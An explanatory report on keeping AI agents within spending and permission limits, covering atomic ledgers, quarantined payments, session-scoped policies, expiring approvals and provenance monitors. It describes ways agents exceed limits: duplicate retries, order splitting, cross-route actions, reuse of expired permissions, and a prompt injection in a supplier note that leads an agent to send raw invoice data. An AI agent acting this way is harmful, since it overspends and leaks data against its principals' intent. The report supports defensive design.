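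*Token Budgets* simulated the second kind of error in sets of 1,000 sessions, each with a two-cent budget. With accurate reports, no session went over budget. When the reports showed half the true cost, 666 sessions went over, and spending exceeded the budget by 13.9% on average. When they showed a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of 137.9%.

The first of those overruns may seem small for a report that understates the cost by half. It was probably limited because each new call still needed room for a full reservation, which was a large part of the two-cent budget. Under a larger budget, the reservation would matter less, and spending could approach twice the limit.

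Such errors can occur even when the provider is honest. *Token Budgets* cites four bug reports from Pydantic's agent framework about missing or wrong usage data. If a caller stops a response partway, the final usage figures may never arrive. An estimate based on the text sent so far, like the one Anthropic's gateway makes, can miss hidden reasoning.

When a cost figure is missing, the safest response is to charge the full reservation until a reliable figure arrives. A company can also compare the ledger with the provider's bill. In the simulation where reported costs were a fifth of true costs, making this comparison after every third call reduced the number of sessions over budget from 1,000 to 593 and the average overrun from 138% to 22.9%. This works only if the billing data arrive promptly.

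Charges for hidden reasoning are hard to check because the customer can't count tokens that the provider doesn't show. Charging only for visible text would avoid this problem, but in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a study of x402 payments, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no such price can be fair to both the customer and the provider.

Suppose the same visible answer costs the seller 1 cent to produce with little reasoning and 16 cents with a lot. At a fixed price of *P* cents, an honest buyer who needs little reasoning pays *P* times the cost of the answer, while a buyer who deliberately provokes long reasoning pays only *P*/16 of it. The overcharge factor, *P*, and the undercharge factor, 16/*P*, always multiply to 16, so reducing one increases the other. The best compromise is therefore 4 cents, where both factors equal 4 and the first buyer pays four times the cost while the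 second pays a quarter of it.

In this study the buyer cheats at the seller's expense, so it isn't evidence that model providers overbill, but it does explain why sellers have good reason to charge for tokens that buyers can't see. Ling and colleagues mention two possible checks. An auditing method called CoIn detected 94.7% of false counts of reasoning tokens, and secure hardware could sign the true count. Until providers adopt a check like these, a company has to budget using token counts it can't verify.

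### Tools with an unknown price or effect

Most tools that agents can buy through x402 have a fixed price, so their exact cost can be reserved in advance. Ling and colleagues examined a public registry of these services and found that less than 1% used the protocol's variable-price option, "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges the actual cost afterwards.

An authorised maximum works as a reservation only if someone locks the money. Ling and colleagues gave a buyer an allowance of one cent and sent 50 requests at once to an AI service. The service checked each request against the same unspent allowance and answered all 50. The answers were worth about 4.7 cents, but only four payments went through, totalling about a tenth of a cent. One cent would have covered about ten requests, so some of the payments were probably blocked by something other than an empty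 allowance, perhaps a limit on payments per second.

They propose putting the maximum cost in escrow before the work starts, then paying the seller the actual cost and refunding the rest. Escrow is slower and adds fees. For long answers, they suggest collecting payment in stages instead. With a payment after every 1,000 tokens, the seller could lose at most a tenth of a cent if the buyer disconnected. A company could similarly limit its own exposure by requesting a long report in parts, though it might have to pay for the input again each time.

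Some budgets count effects instead of money. Suppose an agent may delete at most 100 customer records a day, and it asks a tool to delete every customer who hasn't ordered for two years. The request doesn't include the number of records. The tool could count them first and find 80, but more customers might pass the two-year mark before the deletion runs. It is safer if the tool also accepts a maximum. The system can then reserve 80 deletions, limit the database to that many, and afterwards replace the reservation with the number actually deleted.

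*Agent libOS* takes similar precautions with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. Before authorising an operation, it can inspect the repository without changing it, and it repeats the inspection when the operation runs in case something has changed. For actions that affect outside services, it records what the agent intends to do and reserves any limited permissions before sending the request. It then settles the reservation according to the outcome, which a timeout can leave unknown.

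Other actions keep costing money after the agent has finished. When the agent in the DN42 case rented five servers, the price per hour was known, but nothing limited the number of hours. A system can reserve enough money for a fixed period, such as one day, if it also schedules a shutdown that the agent can't cancel. If neither the seller nor the tool sets a maximum cost, no estimate can guarantee that the action will stay within the budget. The company then has to pay from an account that holds only what it can afford to lose, or have a person approve the action.

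## Whether one total can hold across parallel agents, retries and crashes

Two agents that draw on the same budget at the same moment can overspend it, even if their cost estimates are accurate. If $100 remains and two sub-agents both check that balance before either records a $90 order, the company spends $180. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on timing.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that to prevent this, the system has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible (atomic) step. A database can do this with a single conditional update, which adds $90 to the reserved amount only if the spent and reserved amounts would still fit in the budget. The database handles the two updates one after the other. The first leaves $10 and the second changes nothing, so the second sub-agent is refused. The locks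 in the *Token Budgets* delegation experiment had the same effect.

Atomic reservations work only if all the agents use the same count. An early version of TokenOps kept separate counts, so a research agent and a summarising agent could together spend $4 under a single $2 budget. That version had passed all of Microsoft's tests. Microsoft then moved the count into one shared ledger, and the summariser now starts with whatever part of the budget the research agent hasn't spent.

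By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger after each call. That is enough when agents take turns, as they did in this test, but agents working simultaneously can miss each other's spending. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. Two agents can still read the same total before either one's spending is recorded, so the ledger also has to reserve the money in the same step as the read.

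### A refund followed by a late payment

A shared ledger with atomic reservations can still miscount spending when a reply is lost. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which three paid actions go through on a budget for two. Each action costs $90, so the budget is $180, and the purchasing agent gives half to each of two sub-agents, A and B. The amounts below are in dollars.

| Step | Available | Reserved | Recorded as spent | Actually paid |
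|---|---|---|---|---|
| B buys paper | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| A reserves $90 and sends a payment | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| No reply arrives, so the system assumes A has failed and refunds its $90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B spends the refunded $90 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| A's payment completes | 0 | 0 | 180 | 270 |

The company has paid $270, even though the ledger adds up to $180 at every step and the shares always satisfy the conservation rule in Agent Contracts.

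Waiting longer before the refund makes the error less likely but doesn't rule it out. When the wait ends, the system has the same information whether the payment failed or went through with a delayed reply, so it can't limit refunds to payments that failed.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain action charged until someone can establish its outcome. In the example, A's $90 stays unavailable after the timeout, so B's second purchase fails. When A's payment completes, the total is exactly $180. The charge can end in three ways:

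- An authenticated receipt arrives. The ledger then settles the reservation at the actual cost.
- The payment gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and never will. The ledger then returns the full amount.
- Nobody can find out, and an administrator writes the money off. It never becomes available again, even if a receipt arrives later.

For the second outcome, the gateway has to install a fence, a rule that makes it reject the old payment request if it arrives late. The gateway may have accepted the request before installing the fence, so the proof has to show both that the gateway had not already accepted the request and that the fence now blocks it.

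Many payment services already detect duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program resends a request. This would stop A from paying twice for its own order, but it wouldn't stop B's second purchase, because that is a different order with a different key.

### Accounting for every dollar

To keep uncertain money visible, Zhu and Wang divide the budget into six parts that must always add up to the original amount:

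> available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

- Available money is free to spend.
- Money in transit has left one agent's share but hasn't yet reached another's.
- Reserved money is for an action that the system has definitely not sent.
- Quarantined money is for an action that the system may have sent and whose outcome is unknown.
- Committed money has paid for a confirmed action.
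- Forfeited money is what an administrator has written off.
- The issued amount is the original budget.

For a $500 budget, the ledger might contain $40 available, $100 in transit to a sub-agent, $90 reserved, $90 quarantined and $180 committed. If the administrator writes off the quarantined payment, $90 moves to the forfeited part and the total is still $500.

The equation applies separately to each resource. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an operation reserves $10.00 and three calls, and the receipt confirms $7.30 and one call. The ledger returns $2.70 and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes. If a different receipt shows $8.20 for the operation, the ledger rejects it as a conflict.

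The distinction between reserved and quarantined money matters after a crash. The system records the reservation, moves the money to quarantine, and only then sends the request. If the program crashes before quarantining the money, it can safely release it on restart, because it can't have sent the request. If it crashes later, the money stays in quarantine, even though the request may never have been sent. Sending the request before quarantining the money would be worse, because a crash could leave a real payment that the ledger counts as unsent. A routine clean-up job that releases every old reservation, including quarantined money, would bring back the late-payment error.

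Agents can also overcount a budget when they combine their results. Suppose two sub-agents share a $100 balance and both report it to a reviewing agent. If the reviewer adds the two reports, it gets $200. Zhu and Wang's ledger prevents this by tracking which units of the budget each share contains and rejecting any merger of shares that overlap.

The equation covers only the ledger, which also balanced in the faulty example. Zhu and Wang therefore also require every real payment to correspond to exactly one charged operation. Together with a limit on each operation's cost, this requirement keeps confirmed spending plus the maximum cost of uncertain payments within the budget.

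### When the network breaks

Some agents may lose their connection to the ledger while they can still reach a shop. Suppose the budget has enough left for one more purchase, and a network failure separates two agents that both have this information. Could both still be allowed to make the purchase?

Zhu and Wang prove that this would risk overspending:

1. If only the first agent receives a request to buy, it has to approve, because the money is available.
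2. If only the second agent receives a request, it has to approve for the same reason.
3. If both receive requests, each has exactly the same information as when it was alone. Both therefore approve, and the company pays twice.

Deciding at random doesn't help, because some random choices would still lead both agents to approve. The company has to accept that at least one agent will refuse a purchase the budget would have covered. It can choose which agent by assigning the remaining money before the break.

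In the 1980s, database designers developed a version of this called escrow transactions. When many transactions need to reduce the same number, such as the stock of a popular product, each sets aside the amount it might take, and others can proceed as long as enough remains. If each transaction instead locked the number until it finished, the others would have to wait.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to databases with copies in several places. Its bounded counter divides the distance between a number and its limit into rights. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights to subtract one, and each of three copies might get 10. A copy can subtract without contacting the others as long as it has enough rights. When it runs out, it has to refuse the subtraction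 or get more rights from another copy.

### Dividing $500 among three sites

Suppose the company runs purchasing agents at three sites and divides its $500 into shares of $167, $167 and $166. Each site can spend its share even when it can't reach the others, and the three together can't exceed $500.

If every order costs $90, each site can place one. The sites then have $77, $77 and $76 left, so none can place a second. Together they have spent $270 and cannot use the remaining $230. A single shared ledger would have allowed five orders for $450. More of the budget goes unspent when demand is uneven. If only the first site has anything to buy, it can place one order, and $410 goes unused.

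Transfers can recover most of this while the network works. Each site calculates its balance as:

> balance = initial share + amounts received − amounts given away − amount spent

If the second site gives the first $13, the first has 167 + 13 − 0 − 90 = $90 and can place another order. The second site then has $64. It gives $14 to the third, which also reaches $90 and places the fifth order. The company has now spent $450, and the remaining $50 is at the second site.

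A site can safely use this formula with out-of-date information. Only the site itself records what it spends and gives away, so those figures are always complete. It may not yet have received the record of a transfer from another site, but that only makes its balance look too low.

The design also avoids counting a budget message twice if it arrives twice. Sites exchange running totals, such as "$13 given to the first site so far", and keep the larger figure when two reports differ. Zhu and Wang instead give each transfer its own identifier and allow only one final decision about it, so a receiver can't accept the same transfer twice and the sender can't take back money the receiver has accepted.

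*Just-Right Consistency* (2018) illustrates the benefit of bounded counters with a health system's budget. A site has to contact others only when its share of the budget is too small, so a network failure affects spending only then. *Stingray* (2025) applies the same kind of counter to digital-currency accounts, which lets users make payments from one balance without the whole network first agreeing on the order of the payments.

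For most agents, a single ledger is probably better than a divided budget. Balegas and colleagues designed their counter for online services, where contacting distant data centres can add hundreds of milliseconds to a user's request. That delay matters much less to an agent that waits several seconds for each model call. Dividing the budget makes more sense if agents must keep buying during a network failure, or if they make a large number of cheap calls. The company can also keep most of the budget in a central ledger and give each site a small emergency share.

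### How Zhu and Wang tested their design

Zhu and Wang proved their guarantees mathematically and also searched for violations in a small version of the system with two agents and two units of budget. They found none in any of the 16,592 states that the system could reach. When they changed the rules to refund money after a timeout, they found a violation within a few steps.

They also built a prototype with separate databases for the ledger and the gateway. In ten scenarios, they killed running processes nine times, including immediately before and after important database writes. An independent checker found no violations in those ten, and it detected the error in an eleventh scenario that deliberately used the timeout refund.

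These tests are good evidence that the refund rule causes the overspending and that the proposed order of writes survives the crashes Zhu and Wang tried. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, because they used no commercial payment provider or language model and the prototype didn't include transfers between separate ledgers. Zhu and Wang are both affiliated with Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents, and they did not release the test code with the paper.

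The guarantee also requires every paid action to pass through the gateway, which must recognise repeated requests, block old ones, report authoritatively what happened and never charge more than the reservation. If a shop's checkout can't report what happened to an order, the ledger can still avoid an unsafe refund, but the money may stay in quarantine indefinitely. A faulty sub-agent could also tie up its whole share by starting payments whose outcomes nobody can establish, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each sub-agent can reserve.

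### Tying retries to one approval

In the late-payment example, a second agent spent the refunded money. A single agent can cause a similar loss by repeating a request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The system issues a credential that works once, and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new credential, and a second $500 leaves the account, even though each credential worked only once, as intended.

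Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run included one of these problems, so the figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use, but a system should still expect repeated requests whenever a reply goes missing.

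Their protocol, CapLease, ties the permission to the user's approval instead of to each credential. A durable ledger, which survives crashes, stores the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the agent may carry it out. Each permitted use goes through three stages:

1. Issued: the use is available. If the agent asks for permission again, it gets the existing record, not a new one.
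2. Prepared: one request has claimed the use in an atomic step, and the ledger has assigned it an idempotency key.
3. Committed: the service has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the program crashes after the second stage, it retries with the same key. A service that supports such keys returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted processes, CapLease produced no duplicate actions when the service supported the keys. Duplicates occurred when the service ignored them, because the ledger can limit approvals but can't determine whether an unanswered request went through.

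Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, and it prevented duplicates equally well. The protection therefore comes from the durable record, so a company that already has a reliable central ledger could add these stages to it without adopting a new kind of credential. CapLease limits how many times an agent can use an approval, so the company would still need to keep a separate dollar total.

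### Replacing an uncertain request

Retrying with the same key works when the agent is repeating exactly the same request, but sometimes it needs to abandon that request and send a new one. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) allows this but keeps the original reservation charged while the outcome is uncertain. The system can release the reservation, or transfer it to a single replacement request, only after it has proof that the first request had no effect and the provider has blocked it from taking effect later.

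AID-Guard also rechecks the request just before sending it. This prevents a compromised agent from changing the recipient after getting a payment approved, a change that a correct count wouldn't detect.

Tong and colleagues tested the approach with real providers, though without real charges. In 30 trials with the test version of Stripe, a payment service, they cancelled a payment and then tried to confirm it. Stripe rejected the confirmation each time, and one replacement payment went through. In 30 more trials, they sent the confirmation and cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials don't show what happens when the payment goes through first. Ten trials with a crash after Stripe cancelled the payment but before the cancellation was recorded locally also produced no duplicate payments.

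The block may expire. The email service Resend, also tested, keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, so AID-Guard's guarantee there lasts only that long. The protection was slow in this unoptimised prototype. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without it, and recovery averaged 14.5 seconds when there was proof that nothing had happened. Such delays may be acceptable for a large payment but not for thousands of small calls.

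### When the agent changes its request

Ordinary software usually retries by sending the same request again, but an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. Zhou and Zhang warn that the agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool, so the identifier that would catch an ordinary duplicate no longer matches.

Some changes affect only a request's wording, so CapLease converts each request to a standard form before comparing it with earlier ones. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of requests that looked different but had the same effect. The share not recognized as equivalent fell from 13.9% (about 45 pairs) to 0.9% (three pairs). The method also correctly distinguished the requests in all of another 324 pairs that looked similar but had different effects.

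A change of plan is harder to detect. Suppose the agent orders two packs of paper for $180, gets no reply and then places two separate $90 orders at another shop. Converting the orders to a standard form wouldn't make either new order match the first. CapLease would require the user to approve the new orders, because they don't match the original confirmation. But companies usually give an agent a general budget for office supplies so that they don't have to approve every order.

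Requiring an exact match can also block useful work. In Tong and colleagues' tests on ordinary tasks, AID-Guard's strictest setting reduced the number of tasks completed from 41 to 20 out of 48 for one model, and from 42 to 25 for another. In 33 of the 38 additional failures, the model called a permitted tool with arguments that didn't match the approved ones. In a later test, the models completed 22 and 26 tasks under a looser form of approval that allowed up to three calls, compared with 12 and 17 under the strict form. But an approval that covers three calls could also allow two unwanted repeats.

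The budget can still hold when duplicate detection fails, if the uncertain order stays charged. Suppose an agent has spent $200 of its $500 when a $180 order times out. While that order is in quarantine, its $180 stays charged, which leaves $120. The agent then tries to place two $90 replacement orders. The first goes through, and the second fails because only $30 is left. Even if the original order later goes through, the total is $470. If the system had refunded the $180 after the timeout, both replacements would have gone through, and the total could have reached $560.

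The office may still end up with three packs of paper when it wanted two. To prevent that, the harness must confirm whether the first order went through before letting the agent place another. If the shop can't answer, the harness can at least tell the agent that the order may have gone through, so the agent doesn't plan as if the paper were still missing.

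## Which earlier actions should count together

A ledger can stay accurate through crashes, retries and parallel agents and still add up the wrong set of actions. AWS's temporal policies, the gateway rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account, apply their limits within one session. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session identifier, so starting a new session starts a new count. If the purchasing agent makes five $90 purchases in each of three sessions on Monday, each session correctly records $450, which is within the $500 limit, but the company has spent $1,350.

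Callers can reset the count without trying to evade the limit. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation, so an employee who closes a chat at noon and opens another gets a fresh limit. Administrators can also reset the count by accident. When they add or change a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and callers have to start new ones with empty histories. So if a company lowers its limit at noon because an agent is spending too fast, the morning's spending no longer counts toward the limit.

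A limit can also cover the right period but add up the wrong events. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that trades shares for a private bank's clients and may trade at most $60,000 per session. The example's policy code adds up a cost field from the agent's requests for market prices instead of from its trades. Looking up a price presumably costs the client nothing, so the total would stay at zero however much the agent traded.

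### Session, run, key, user or payer

AWS lets the customer decide what counts as a session and compares four choices. By default, it recommends one session per conversation. One session per user keeps a single count across all of that person's conversations, which suits a daily budget. One session per task suits work with many steps, but the customer's software has to track which identifier belongs to which task. One session per request leaves no history, which in practice disables the policies.

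The gateway combines the identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so two callers who send the same identifier still get separate counts. On a gateway without authentication, they share a count, and one caller's purchases use up the other's limit.

AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. If a budget used one session per user, ten sub-agents working for the same user would have to wait for one another at the gateway.

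Sessions are only one way to group actions. The main alternatives have different gaps.

| Count by | What goes into the total | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Requests with the same identifier and caller | The same caller's other sessions |
| Run | One task, including its sub-agents | The same task started again |
| Key | Everything that uses one credential | Parts of a task that use other keys |
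| User | Everything agents do under one person's identity | Colleagues' agents, and agents that use their own identity |
| Payer | Everything one account pays for | Other accounts, and effects that cost nothing, such as deletions |

These groups overlap, but one doesn't always contain the other, and limiting each narrow group doesn't enforce a limit on a wider one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* gives an example in which two agents, each allowed one purchase, make two purchases between them.

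Actions may also be counted separately because an agent can perform them by different routes. An agent that operates a computer may be able to delete a file through a window, a typed command, an API, a script or a tool server. If each route has its own limit of 100 deletions, the agent can delete 500 files. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes converting every request into a standard description of its effect, including the quantity, before checking it. A single limit can then cover deletions by every route.

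The reference version covers 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes. Approval for one route doesn't carry over to another, because a command may have different default settings from the equivalent button. The guarantee covers only listed routes, so deletions through an unlisted command would not be counted.

### How banks add up cash

For decades, American banks have had to decide which transactions to count together, because they must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in cash into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must treat them as one transaction of $11,000. The total includes cash the person deposits into any account, as well as transactions that other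 people make on that person's behalf.

Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so the bank can't total each branch's transactions separately.

The duty to combine transactions depends on what the institution knows. FinCEN considered a money-transfer company whose customer handed cash to two of its agents (businesses that take payments for the company) on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. Better checks by the agents would have made no difference, since only the company could add the two amounts. Similarly, a shop that receives one order from an AI purchasing agent can't add it to orders the agent placed elsewhere without knowing about them.

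Deciding who counts as one person is harder. In another case, a Mr. Smith was the main owner of several businesses with accounts at one bank. FinCEN said common ownership alone doesn't require the bank to combine the businesses' transactions, and that the answer depends on all the facts and circumstances. A company can't easily turn that standard into a rule for a gateway.

A depositor can also get around a daily total by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. A separate law, the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it illegal to arrange transactions to evade the report. Intent is a poor test for an agent. It might split a $180 order into two $90 requests because the shop sells one pack at a time, or because the gateway has just refused the full order, and the requests look the same in either case. A running total stops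 the split order whatever the reason for it.

The bank rule can be broad because it leads to a report, so wrongly combining two deposits only creates some paperwork. Under a hard limit, the same mistake would block a purchase.

### Four ways in which compliant steps break a policy

A workflow can exceed a limit on a total even if no one splits a large transaction into smaller ones, which is the practice banks worry about. In their September 2026 taxonomy, Kurady and colleagues define a compositional policy violation as a workflow in which every step complies with its own rule but the whole breaks the policy that governs it. They describe four types, mostly with examples from insurance.

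In threshold laundering, a system checks a quantity before it has finished changing. An insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years:

1. One agent reads a record of past claims and finds losses of $210,000.
2. The referral check compares $210,000 with $250,000 and sends the account for an automatic quote.
3. Another agent processes a document that arrived later and adds a valid claim of $75,000.
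4. The system issues the quote. Losses now stand at $285,000, and no manager has reviewed the account.

The check in step 2 was correct for the figure it received. The agent in step 3 did its job and had no referral rule to apply. The remedy is to repeat the check on the final figure just before the insurer commits itself. Kurady and colleagues argue that moving the original check to the end isn't a general solution, because a workflow may have several limits on quantities that become final at different times. Their own remedy also comes at the end, but it has access to every quantity, so it doesn't depend on what an earlier step passed along.

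In a cumulative sum violation, nobody checks the total, as with the three $90 purchases in the first section. The combined quantities can be of different kinds. For example, a loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt ratio might each pass while a risk score that combines them would fail. The company has to add a check on the combined result, because there is no existing one to repeat.

Authority creep affects the rule for who makes a decision. The insurer in this example sends any application with three or more significant irregularities to a senior reviewer. The first agent finds four. A second agent corrects an address, which removes one. A third matches a claim to one already on file, which removes another, and a fourth dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The router receives a count of one and doesn't escalate the case. To fix this, the router would have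 to trace its count back to the original evidence.

Kurady and colleagues exclude plain corrections from this type because removing a true duplicate involves no discretion. This exclusion weakens their example. If the address and the matched claim were both simple errors, the true count was two and the router acted correctly. The workflow broke the policy only if at least two of the three removals were judgement calls.

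Context collapse happens when each agent summarises the file for the next. In one example, an application contains five facts that together justify a referral, but each summary leaves something out. One mentions a past loss of $180,000 but not that it is under investigation. The human reviewer receives only one of the five facts and, despite reading the file carefully, approves the application. Preventing this requires keeping the original application and basing the decision on it, which Kurady and colleagues admit can cost nearly as much as deciding without automation.

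The paper contains definitions and a design for a detector, but no original measurements. The detector would collect every event, reconstruct the workflow's state, apply the policies, then look for violations across the sequence. Kurady and colleagues don't report running it, even on simulated workflows, so the paper doesn't show how common these violations are or how many the detector would catch. The clearest measurement they mention comes from another study, of financial summaries, in which facts that set the context fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one round of compression.

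They also require the detector to keep the full history and recalculate every quantity from the original records. A budget needs those records only when an earlier step may have gotten an amount wrong, for example by treating a new charge as a duplicate and leaving it out.

### When reading one file closes another

Some rules depend on which things an agent has done, so a total can't enforce them. The best-known example is the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 for consultants whose clients compete with each other. Each client's confidential files form a dataset, and the datasets of rival clients belong to the same conflict class. A consultant who hasn't read anything yet can start anywhere. From then on, the rule is:

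> A consultant may access dataset *d* only if they have not already read another dataset in the same conflict class as *d*.

For example, a research agent might work for a consultancy whose clients are two rival banks, North and South, and an oil company. Once the agent has read North's files, it can no longer open South's, but it can still open the oil company's. If it had started with South's files, it would have lost access to North's instead. The same request for South's file is therefore allowed or denied depending on what the agent has already read.

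Two agents could get around this rule by working together. One reads North's figures and copies them into the oil company's files, where an agent working for South finds them. The model therefore also bars an agent that has read one client's confidential files from writing to another client's. This is severe, because an agent that has legitimately read both North's and the oil company's files can no longer write to either.

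In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to run programs from the web safely developed a more general approach called history-based access control, in which a program's permissions depend on what it has already done. A typical rule lets a program read local files or connect to the network, but blocks network connections once it has read a file. In a similar AWS example, after a healthcare agent reads a patient's record, the gateway blocks its calls to outside services for the rest of the session.

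Ending the restriction with the session is easier to defend than resetting a budget, because a new session doesn't bring back spent money. If each session starts with an empty context and no shared files, an agent in a new session doesn't have the patient's data and can't leak it. But if the agent saved the record to a file or long-term memory, it can read the record in the next session and send it out, and that session's history won't show the original access. The restriction should therefore last as long as the agent can access the data.

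### Approvals that outlive their task

Counting more history makes a spending limit stricter, but making an approval last longer or cover more actions allows the agent to do more.

Stored approvals can accumulate quickly in ordinary use. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the approval rules of four coding agents to a series of harmless programming tasks. They then took later actions that would have needed approval at the start and measured what share could now go ahead without it.

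In Goose, an approval covers every use of the same tool, and the share reached 100% after one task. Gemini CLI stores the name of the command, and its share rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex matches the beginning of the full command, and its share was only 12% after 64 tasks. OpenCode matches the exact command, and its share was 11% after the same number. Zhang and colleagues also found that accumulated approvals made attacks on agents more likely to succeed.

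Another approach is to withdraw each permission when the work that required it is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor called PORTICO that does this for coding agents. In one of its tasks, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for a second source file, which a written contract for the task lists as available on request. PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for this part of the task.
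3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. The monitor runs the tests. When they pass, PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO uses trusted events, such as the result of a test that the monitor itself ran, to determine when the permission ends. The agent can't extend or end the permission by saying whether it has finished.

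For comparison, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent tried to use its old permission afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the comparison version allowed it every time. In six further cases, Santos-Grueiro instructed a live model to reuse an expired permission to change files, alter version-control data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the comparison version blocked none.

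A system that never withdraws permissions necessarily allows their reuse, so these results mainly confirm that PORTICO works as designed. They don't measure how often an agent would reuse an old permission without being told to.

On 185 runs of tasks that often needed extra access, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. With only their initial permissions and no way to ask for more, they completed 21%. PORTICO kept every run within its permitted scope, compared with 92% for the fixed list. In a separate set of 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed open for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and to agents that didn't ask again.

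Withdrawing a permission also poses a timing problem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a call the monitor allowed just before it withdrew a permission may not have taken effect yet. The system has to finish such calls before it withdraws the permission, or check the permission again immediately before each call takes effect.

### Judging an action by what came before it

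Requiring approval for every action wouldn't solve the problem if the approver can't tell what each action completes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the reason to refuse is that the agent copied raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

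Their monitor records what the agent does and traces each file back to everything the agent read to make it, including the sources of those inputs. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. It can allow the action, report a violation, or report that the evidence is incomplete. A file of totals also traces back to the raw invoices, so the monitor has to consider how the agent produced the file as well as where its contents came from.

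Hossain and colleagues tested how much this history helps human reviewers. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six requests that broke the user's instructions and six that didn't.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
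| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two screens presented the same facts in different arrangements. After adjustment, the new arrangement was associated with a reduction in violations of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 with either screen. Reviewers who saw more history also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

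The software monitor did better, detecting 89.2% of 120 violating actions. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions on its own, the share of violations that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

### A running total of disclosure

An agent can also reveal too much through a series of answers that are each harmless. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy for statistics, gives a way to add up the risk. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that nobody can tell from the answer whether a particular person's record is in the data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *A*:

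> Pr[answer from *D* is in *A*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[answer from *D*′ is in *A*]

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Over ten such answers, the factors multiply to at most 1.105¹⁰, or about 2.72, which is *e*¹, so the values of ε add up. A privacy budget of 1 therefore covers ten queries at 0.1 each, and the system refuses the eleventh, just as it would with a budget in dollars. More advanced methods can prove a smaller total when there are many queries, but the simple sum is always a valid upper bound.

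The total is necessary because an agent can reduce the noise by repeating a query. If an agent asks how many customers have a certain illness, the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 customers. If it asks ten times and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls to about 4.5. FactGate, the database gateway described earlier, counts a repeated fact only once, but a privacy budget has to count every repeat unless the system stores its first answer and returns it each time.

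Differential privacy also specifies precisely which queries count together, namely those that draw on the same person's record. Suppose ten queries, each with a privacy loss of 0.1, are about customers in ten different cities. If each customer lives in only one of those cities, the total privacy loss is 0.1, because each record affects only one answer. If all ten queries are about the same city, the total is 1.

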